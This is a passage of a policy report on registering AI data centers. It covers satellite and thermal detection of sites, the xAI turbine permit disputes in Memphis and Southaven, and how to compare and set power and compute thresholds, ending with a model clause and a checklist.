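| Commercial thermal satellite | 3.5 m | 2 | Warm and cold parts of a site |
| Aircraft or drone, visible light | A few centimeters | Thousands | Details of individual machines |

Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Checking a known address is therefore cheap, but buying sharp images of a whole country would be expensive. The federation also considers visible-light imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch succeeded in Mississippi, but its analysts already knew which county to search.

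Images work best for tracking construction. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that would open by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". A registrar could similarly compare images with a developer's claims to check whether a site listed as planned has already been built.

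The outside of a finished building changes very little, so analysts have to look for smaller signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, gives several. Satellites often record different colors at slightly different moments, so spinning fan blades leave colored traces in the image. Epoch saw these traces on a completed building's cooling towers in June 2025 and counted the building as operating, at 42 MW of IT power. In March 2026 it saw water vapor above some of the same towers. A second building had towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch did not count it until May, when the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building brought the total to 170 MW in August.

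These dates are much less certain than the presence of the buildings. An earlier edition of Epoch's data put Horinger at 150 MW by February 2026, more than three times the 42 MW in the November edition for March 2026. The change suggests that Epoch had counted buildings as running before they were. Horinger also has a zone without the heavy cooling that Epoch associates with AI, so the amount of cooling can help distinguish AI halls from ordinary ones on the same campus. However, other facilities with large cooling plants can look similar.

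### What a thermal camera adds

A thermal infrared camera records the radiation that warm surfaces emit, so it works at night and can show whether equipment is hot. This makes it better than an ordinary camera at distinguishing cooling units that are running from those that are only installed. The monitoring company SynMax flew a thermal drone over a data center in Vineland that included a 50 MW unit with a reported startup date of October 2025. Cooling equipment covered the roof, but all of it was cold, so SynMax concluded that the 50 MW unit was not yet energized. A registrar with only a visible-light image might have listed that unit as operating.

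Satellites can do a coarser version of the same check. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the company's 3.5-meter images can reveal a site starting up days or weeks before an announcement. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is doubtful because thick cloud blocks thermal radiation. SatVu and SynMax both sell monitoring, so neither is an independent judge of how well it works.

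Estimating a site's power in megawatts from its temperature is much harder than telling whether it is warm or cold. Air carries away heat at a rate equal to its mass flow times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. A cooling plant can remove 10 MW by warming about 1,000 kilograms of air a second by 10°C, or 2,000 kilograms by 5°C. The plant would look cooler in the second case, although it removed the same heat. A thermal camera also mostly picks up the temperature of the equipment's surfaces, not of the air leaving it.

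Evaporation causes a larger problem because water absorbs a lot of energy as it turns to vapor, without getting hotter. A cooling tower that evaporates about four liters a second can remove 10 MW of heat while staying fairly cool, whereas an air-cooled chiller with the same load will usually look hotter. An analyst who didn't know how the sites were cooled could therefore rank one with a cooling tower below an air-cooled one that uses less power.

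Weather and season affect both kinds of sensor:

- On a sunny afternoon, a roof can be hot with no servers under it, so a picture taken at night is easier to interpret.
- Wind carries heat away and cools the surfaces.
- In cold weather the plant needs less effort to remove the same heat, and some fans may stop. The building would then look less busy than it is.
- Vapor is easiest to see on cold days, so its absence in July means little.

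Nobody appears to have published a test comparing power estimates from thermal images of data centers with metered electricity use. The available evidence supports using heat to judge whether equipment is running, but not to estimate its power in megawatts. A register could help fill that gap because the regulator would know the metered load of every registered site. It could order thermal images of, say, 30 sites in different seasons, then measure how accurately analysts could predict the meter readings from the images.

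### How small a site can be before it blends in

The method works best at sites far above any likely threshold. The 96 data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, an average of 157 MW each. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. That is much higher than the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported from an earlier edition, although the two shares measure different things. Epoch AI notes that it may have missed a significant amount of computing spread across many sites below 100 MW.

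Koopmanschap and Barten analyze how the visible evidence changes for smaller facilities. They measure size in H100-equivalents, which they estimate at roughly 1 kW each.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How detectable it is if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large outdoor plant | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly detectable |
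| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to tell from an ordinary building |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | No distinguishing feature |

The argument for 10,000 is that a cluster of that size needs a lot of cooling but fits in a small building of about 2,000 square meters. Among US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters, 3% have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The towers for a 10 MW load also stand in tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small rooftop units on some offices. An array beside a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

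Cooling towers of this kind no longer help identify a data center at 1,000 H100-equivalents, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The air-cooled chillers at a 1 MW site are the same as those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, the equipment is even more common, since 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning. A sharper camera doesn't help much when the equipment is the same. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about aircraft, which also need permission to fly over the site.

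A facility's heat output depends on the power it draws, so a 10 MW facility full of Rubin chips would be no easier to see than one full of H100s, even though it would have about 2.7 times the computing capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW figure comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites, so it's unclear how reliable the classifier is. At the 95% confidence level, finding 10 out of 10 large sites would imply a true success rate of at least 74%, while finding 100 out of 100 would imply at least 97%.

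The test also leaves the detection limit uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten say the classifier missed every site below 10 MW in the available sample. If so, the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. They also don't report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which a regulator would have to know before using it across a whole state.

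Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single analysis like this one can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but can't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities than public researchers can. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

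These results are fairly encouraging for a domestic register with a 50 MW threshold, because that is five times the size at which Clymer's classifier found every site. A 10 MW threshold would leave no margin.

### The turbines in Memphis

The best-known case of outsiders correcting a power record concerns the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1. The local Chamber of Commerce announced the data center at a press conference in June 2024, but outsiders didn't know how it would get its electricity. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented groups that opposed the turbines and later sued xAI, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The table compares the permit record with what people could see.

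| Date | Permit record | Seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | County has no permits on file in reply to a records request | Residents have reported turbines |
| January 2025 | xAI applies to run 15 turbines | No published count |
| April 2025 | Application still pending | Aerial pictures show 35 turbines, and thermal pictures show more than 30 running |
| July 2025 | County approves 15 turbines | xAI has taken away the unpermitted turbines |
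| October 2025 | Permit covers 15 turbines | A satellite picture shows 12 |

The first set of April pictures showed how many turbines were on site, and the second showed how many were giving off heat. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reports 35 turbines, counted from ordinary aerial photographs taken with the help of the flying organization SouthWings. Mayor Paul Young then said that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't confirm or refute that, so the center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. The software developer Simon Willison, citing The Guardian, puts the number giving off heat at 33.

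The pictures showed that the turbines were hot, but whether they needed permits was a legal dispute. Willison quotes a webinar speaker who argued that temporary sources could operate for up to 364 days without a permit, and county officials also said the turbines didn't need one. Opponents appealed, and the local air pollution board dismissed the case as moot in December 2025. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable and temporary turbines require permits. The Federation of American Scientists says that permits for 15 temporary turbines were offered in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the law center's record of an empty permit file in August 2024 and an application in January 2025.

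A similar dispute followed at Southaven, Mississippi, where the xAI affiliate MZX Tech had bought the site of a former power plant. Neighbors began complaining of noise in November 2025, which the Southern Environmental Law Center calls the first public sign that turbines were running there. In January 2026, xAI applied for a permit to run 41 turbines. Floodlight documented the turbines with a thermal drone in *'A different set of rules'*, and DroneXL (2026) reports that at least 15 were still running nearly two weeks after the federal agency's statement. Mississippi approved the permit in March. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April and asked the court in May to order a shutdown.

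A regulator relying on air permits in Memphis would have found none of the turbines in August 2024 and fewer than half of them the following spring. The Southaven generators were on land in an affiliate's name and in a different state from the Colossus 2 data center they powered, so an image of the data center alone would have missed them.

Turbines are easier to check with a thermal camera than servers are, because their exhaust is very hot and each turbine has its own stack. A hot stack shows that a turbine is on, but the turbine could be running at part load, so multiplying the number of hot turbines by their rated power gives the most they could be supplying.

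### What a picture can prove to a registrar

A registrar can use images to establish that a large data center exists at an address, when its buildings went up, and what its approximate power capacity is. Good thermal images can also show that some of the equipment was running on a particular day. This evidence is enough for the registrar to require an answer from an operator who has not registered, or who declared 30 MW at a site with cooling for 100 MW.

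Satellite imagery is not enough to identify the chips in a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised this objection to satellite monitoring in late 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which agrees that imagery can't directly observe chips indoors. Epoch mostly infers its own lists of chips from what each owner was buying about three months earlier.

The picture can still expose a false declaration. An operator with 10,000 H100s needs about 14.5 MW of IT power, at 1.275 kW per chip plus the 14% that Epoch adds for other IT equipment. If the cooling outside could support 60 MW, the operator should be able to explain the remaining capacity. Somebody has to go inside to confirm the answer. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, with no new technology, if they have the right to enter.

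## Power as the only test, a first screen or a backstop

Inspectors can count the chips inside a building, but a regulator first has to decide which operators must file and which buildings to visit. A megawatt threshold can help with that decision in three ways:

- A power-only rule puts every site above the threshold on the register, whatever it computes.
- A two-step rule makes every site above the threshold declare its chips, and keeps only those with enough AI computing on the register.
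- A compute-first rule makes operators register once their chips reach a set computing capacity, and the regulator uses power records to look for operators that haven't.

### The power-only rule

The best argument for a power-only rule is that the regulator doesn't have to rely on the operator's own claims. A utility contract and an air permit are enough to decide who must register. The law also doesn't need to define an AI chip, which is difficult. Scher and Thiergart note that the US government had to revise the definition in its export controls, and that developers might one day pool consumer gaming chips for a large training run. A power-only rule would keep working if AI moved to hardware the drafters hadn't foreseen.

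The main failure of a power threshold is that it misses small sites with a lot of computing, and this gets worse every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If chips also do 40% more work per watt each year, the power needed falls by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 annually. A capability that takes a 50 MW site today would take about 12 MW next year and 3 MW the year after. A 12 MW site is close to the smallest that outsiders can reliably detect, and a 3 MW site is well below that limit. The estimate for algorithms dates from 2024 and could be far off, but even half that rate of progress would soon make a fixed threshold too high.

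Few proposals for AI oversight use megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set thresholds, all in training operations, operations per second or numbers of chips. The other four leave the threshold open.

Scher and Thiergart consider a rule under which each country would disclose its data centers above about 5 MW, but they prefer to track chips. They object that hundreds or thousands of sites would qualify. Some would run a government's classified networks, so that government would resist inspections. Inspectors would still need to look for AI chips, and most sites would have none. Scher and Thiergart accept that these objections are weaker for a domestic register, and write that "focusing on data centers may be sufficient" if the situation is not very adversarial.

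### The two-step rule

A two-step rule tests a site's power capacity first, which outsiders can check, and then its chips, which an inspector can check. A crypto mine that crosses the power threshold files one declaration and is then removed from the register.

That declaration remains useful if the owner later replaces the mining machines with AI servers, because the regulator has a dated statement that no longer matches the building. H.R. 9183, by contrast, would apply only to AI data centers. An operator that doesn't consider its building an AI data center would have no reason to file anything, and the regulator couldn't tell whether an operator that didn't file was being honest.

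A declaration has to be specific enough to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposes that AI chips carry unique identifiers, which inspectors would match against the declared inventory. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), suggests that if a registry needs only rare updates, inspectors might mark hardware with adhesive glitter and photograph it. The random pattern would be hard to copy.

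Harack and colleagues also warn that the world has too many AI chips for inspectors to examine all of them regularly, but a regulator can check a sample. Suppose 5% of the servers at a site contain different chips from those the operator declared. An inspector who opens 60 servers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60). Sampling wouldn't reveal a hall that the operator left off the inventory, so the inspector should also compare the declared chips with the site's power and cooling.

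The second step resembles the exemption that Scher and Thiergart consider for sites with few AI chips. A two-step rule fails mainly at the first step, because operators of sites below the power threshold never have to answer the question about chips.

### The compute-first rule

A compute-first rule targets what an AI regulator cares about. Paper mills, crypto mines and ordinary data centers don't have to file, and more efficient chips don't bring a large cluster below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 worked this way while it was in force.

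The most detailed version is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would require everyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare it to their government. Officials would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, server makers such as Dell, and distributors.

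Power monitoring comes after that, as one of several ways to find clusters that the declarations and sales records missed. Under the draft, unusually high power use would be grounds for an inspection. Inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody had secretly turned one into a data center. According to the draft, governments can also share electricity data more readily than most intelligence.

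A compute-first rule is weak because the regulator has no list of who should have filed. If an operator files nothing, the regulator can't tell whether it has no AI chips or is hiding 20,000 of them. The regulator can use power records to narrow the search among large sites, but not to find a cluster of 16 H100s. For clusters that small, the draft treaty relies on sales records, whistleblowers, interviews and sting operations against chip smugglers. A domestic regulator would probably want a higher threshold and a requirement that chip sellers report large deliveries.

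### What researchers on AI treaties use power monitoring for

Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties mostly treat power as a backstop. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include power monitoring to find hidden sites and seven include a registry of chip locations.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues think energy monitoring could reveal large undeclared clusters, and that investigators could roughly estimate a site's computing from its energy use. They expect the method to catch only large violations, and they note that an operator could mask its consumption or put the data center inside a power plant. They leave more detailed questions to inspectors who can read chip identifiers and activity logs, and to future chips that report their own location. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported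 growth with its energy use. That comparison could cast doubt on the growth figures but couldn't supply the correct ones, and power records for a data center have a similar limit.

Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence work to show the broad shape of another country's investment in computing and power. These methods can't reliably show what the computers are doing, so their scheme relies on controls over the chips. They also deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency. If that's right, checks have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, and a power threshold is a poor way to find the small ones.

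In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues explain most directly why they chose chips over electricity. They compare the resources that AI development uses, including chips, data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity needs large equipment, but it has many other uses, and tracing a power plant's output to every customer could be difficult. AI chips are specialized and bulky, so an inspector can account for them without examining as much unrelated activity.

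Power meters could still be useful in that scheme, inside data centers that the operator has already declared. They would help inspectors estimate how much computing the chips had done and compare it with the jobs the operator reported. If those jobs accounted for only 60% of the estimate, the operator would have to explain the rest.

These researchers all have a determined government in mind. Power records deserve more weight in a domestic register, where the operator usually doesn't control its utility, but small sites pose the same problem.

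### Five facilities under the three rules

The facilities in this table are invented. The power-only rule has a threshold of 50 MW. The two-step rule requires a declaration at 20 MW, and under the compute-first rule the regulator searches power records for sites of 20 MW or more. Both of these rules set the compute threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2 × 10^19 operations per second in an 8-bit format. Power means all the power available to the site, including from its own generators.

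The chip figures use a PUE of 1.2. They also use an AI share of 80%, except at the rented site and the mine. The small cluster has Rubin chips, and the other AI servers have Blackwell chips.

| Facility | H100-equivalents | Power-only rule | Two-step rule | Compute-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW AI campus | 38,400 | Registers | Declares and stays | Must register, and utility records would expose it if it didn't |
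| 60 MW rented site, with AI at 10% of the IT load | 5,800 | Registers | Declares and leaves | No duty, but may get a letter |
| 80 MW cryptocurrency mine | None | Registers | Declares and leaves | No duty, but may get a letter |
| 18 MW cluster of the newest chips | 25,300 | Missed | Missed | Must register, but the power search wouldn't find it |
| 300 MW off-grid campus now drawing 20 MW | 15,400 now, 231,000 when full | Registers | Declares and stays | Must register, and its turbine permit could expose it if it didn't |

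The power-only rule does worst because it requires the rented site to register but misses the 18 MW cluster, which has more than four times as much AI computing.

The off-grid campus is on the register only because the rule counts all available power. If the rule counted contracted grid capacity, the campus would register as 0 MW. If it counted peak demand, the campus would register as 20 MW, far below a 50 MW threshold and exactly at a 20 MW one. The compute-first rule covers the campus today, but it would have imposed no duty a year earlier if only 5 MW had been running, so a regulator that wanted warning of a 300 MW project would have had to find it some other way.

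The rented site alone is below the compute threshold. But if one AI company rented the same amount of computing at three such sites, it would control 17,400 H100-equivalents. The regulator would see this only if the rule required chips to be totaled for each company that uses them as well as for each building.

Only the compute-first rule legally requires the operator of the 18 MW cluster to register, and only the two-step rule requires the mine's operator to declare that it has no AI chips. A law can impose both duties, requiring operators above the compute threshold to register regardless of their power use and operators above the power threshold to declare their chips regardless of what they compute. The overlap would add little work, since the operator of a large AI campus could meet both duties with one form.

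### Choosing the number

The next table compares four possible power thresholds. The third column gives the computing capacity of a site just below each threshold if it were filled with Rubin chips. The last column shows how long that site would take to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, if it ran at 40% of its peak speed and if Rubin's advantage over the H100 were the same in a 16-bit format.

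| Power threshold | Which of the five facilities it covers | H100-equivalents just below it | Days to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | All five | 14,100 | 208 |
| 20 MW | All but the 18 MW cluster | 28,100 | 104 |
| 50 MW | All but the 18 MW cluster | 70,300 | 42 |
| 100 MW | Only the off-grid campus | 141,000 | 21 |

At any of these thresholds, an unregistered site could take about seven months or less to train a model that SB 53 covers. A drafter therefore can't derive the right number of megawatts from the size of a model. It makes more sense to base the number on how small a site the regulator can find and how many declarations its staff can read, and to let the compute threshold separate the sites that matter from the rest.

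A 100 MW threshold would catch very few sites by mistake, but it would miss the 50 MW AI campus. It suits a regulator that wants to know only about the largest campuses.

With a 50 MW threshold, the regulator could take much of its list from the grid registries that NERC and PJM have planned around the same figure. The threshold would still miss a site with 20,000 H100s. It is the lowest of the four thresholds that seems defensible for a power-only rule, because every crypto mine and payroll data center that such a rule covers stays on the register permanently.

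None of the five facilities falls between 20 and 50 MW, so the two thresholds look equivalent here. In practice, a 20 MW threshold would cover many more AI sites than 50 MW would, along with many more ordinary data centers. It is also twice the size at which detection from outside starts to become unreliable. 20 MW is a reasonable starting threshold for a two-step rule, in which a site without AI files one declaration and leaves the process.

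A 10 MW threshold would cover the 18 MW cluster. But 10 MW is also the detection limit, so the regulator would have trouble finding noncompliant operators near the threshold. A legislature could start at 20 MW and lower the threshold toward 10 MW as chips improve and the regulator gains experience.

The 10,000 figure for computing is also debatable. Baker and colleagues aim their checks at the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents as large data centers. Lawmakers should choose the number based on which models worry them and expect to lower it as algorithms improve.

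### The cost of a filing and the cost of a miss

In a hypothetical case, lowering the power threshold of a two-step rule from 50 to 20 MW brings in 400 more sites, 40 of which turn out to be above the compute threshold. If each declaration costs the operator and the regulator $10,000 together, the change costs $4 million, or $100,000 for each AI site it finds. The lower threshold is then worthwhile if missing an AI site would cost the public more than $100,000. For comparison, Texas charges a large customer at least $100,000 to study its grid connection.

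More generally, it pays to lower the threshold as long as:

extra declarations × cost of each < extra AI sites found × cost of missing one

The harm from missing a site is the hardest of these to estimate. If the register exists to help plan electricity supply, missing an 18 MW cluster does almost no harm. If it exists so that the government can reach whoever is training a dangerous model, the harm from one missed site could exceed the total paid in filing fees. Scher and Thiergart think regulators should weigh the risks of AI against the cost of monitoring, and expect the risks to be the overwhelming consideration in most cases.

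Heavier duties would change the calculation. If every site above the power threshold also had to admit inspectors and install new meters, at a cost of $1 million per site, the same change would cost $400 million, or $10 million for each AI site found. Heavy duties should therefore begin only after the chip declaration, when the regulator knows which sites have AI.

The regulator can also limit the harm from its mistakes by starting with mild measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests responding to unclear findings under a treaty with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the computers. A domestic register would rarely need more than the first two.

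### Building just under the threshold

Operators can also respond to a threshold by staying slightly below it. In England, solar farms above 50 MW used to need approval from the national government, while local councils decided on smaller ones, and developers proposed many of 49.9 MW. The government has since raised the solar threshold to 100 MW. Thresholds based on other quantities have the same effect. France applies a set of labor rules to firms with at least 50 employees, and it has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

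An AI operator could cut a 52 MW site to 49 MW and lose only about 6% of its power. One new generation of chips would more than make up for the lost computing capacity.

Splitting a cluster across several sites takes more effort. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers avoid the report by breaking a large deposit into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Scher and Thiergart report that researchers call the AI equivalent "structured training." In their example, a country replaces one site of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. They expect a government set on breaking a treaty to do this even if it raised costs by 30%. A company would be unlikely to spend that much to avoid filing a form, but it might do so to avoid heavy obligations that came with registration.

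Several features of a rule make this kind of avoidance harder:

- **Adding up.** The rule counts the power of neighboring sites together, and all the chips a company controls anywhere. Federal law takes a similar approach to cash by making it a crime to split deposits in order to avoid the report.
- **A margin.** In a footnote, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests setting the thresholds for separate parts of a check at half the level that matters overall, so that two small violations can't add up to a large one. A regulator worried about 10,000 H100-equivalents could require a short notice at 5,000.
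- **Two units.** An operator that faces both a power threshold and a compute threshold has to stay below both.

The regulator can also look for clusters of sites just below the threshold. If a state had eleven sites between 18 and 20 MW and only two between 20 and 22 MW, it would be worth writing to the operators of the eleven. The pattern wouldn't prove that any one site was sized to avoid registration, since transformers and prefabricated halls come in standard sizes.

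### A model clause

This clause combines the chip declaration of a two-step rule with the duty to register in a compute-first rule. The numbers are starting points.

> (1) The operator of a site with at least 20 MW of available power must declare the type, number and owner of its AI accelerators, even if it has none. It must file within 60 days of signing for the power and again before the first servers run. (2) Any person who controls accelerators that can together perform at least 2 × 10^19 operations per second must register every site that houses them, whatever the site's power. (3) "Available power" means contracted grid supply plus on-site generation that may run all year, added together for all sites within two miles under common control. "Operations per second" means peak speed in an 8-bit format without sparsity. A person "controls" the accelerators that it or its affiliates own,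 or rent for more than 30 days. (4) An operator or registrant must report within 30 days any change that makes its last filing wrong by more than 10%. (5) The agency may obtain utility, permit and chip sales records to find operators that have not filed, and must keep those records confidential. (6) The 20 MW threshold in (1) falls by 20% a year, to a minimum of 10 MW, unless the agency publishes a different figure and its reasons.

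Under this clause, the AI campus and the off-grid campus declare and register, while the rented site and the mine only declare. The 18 MW cluster has to register under line 2, but in the first year the regulator would learn of it only through the operator's honesty or chip sales records. After that year, the power threshold falls to 16 MW, so the operator also has to file a declaration.

For rented sites, regulations under the clause should require tenants to give their chip figures to the landlord, or directly to the agency if the figures are commercially sensitive.

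### A checklist for judging a draft

1. Which megawatts does the draft count, and who holds the record that proves them?
2. Does it include power generated on site?
3. Does it add together neighboring sites, separate contracts and affiliated companies?
4. Must an operator with no AI chips say so?
5. If the draft has a compute threshold, does it specify the number format and include rented chips?
6. Who answers for a building with several tenants?
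7. When does the duty begin, and how does a cancelled or converted site leave the register?
8. Must an operator report new chips that leave its power use unchanged?
9. Can the regulator see utility, permit and sales records without the operator's consent?
10. What happens first when a record and a declaration disagree?
11. How do the thresholds change if nobody acts?
12. Which of the five facilities would the draft catch by mistake, and which would it miss?
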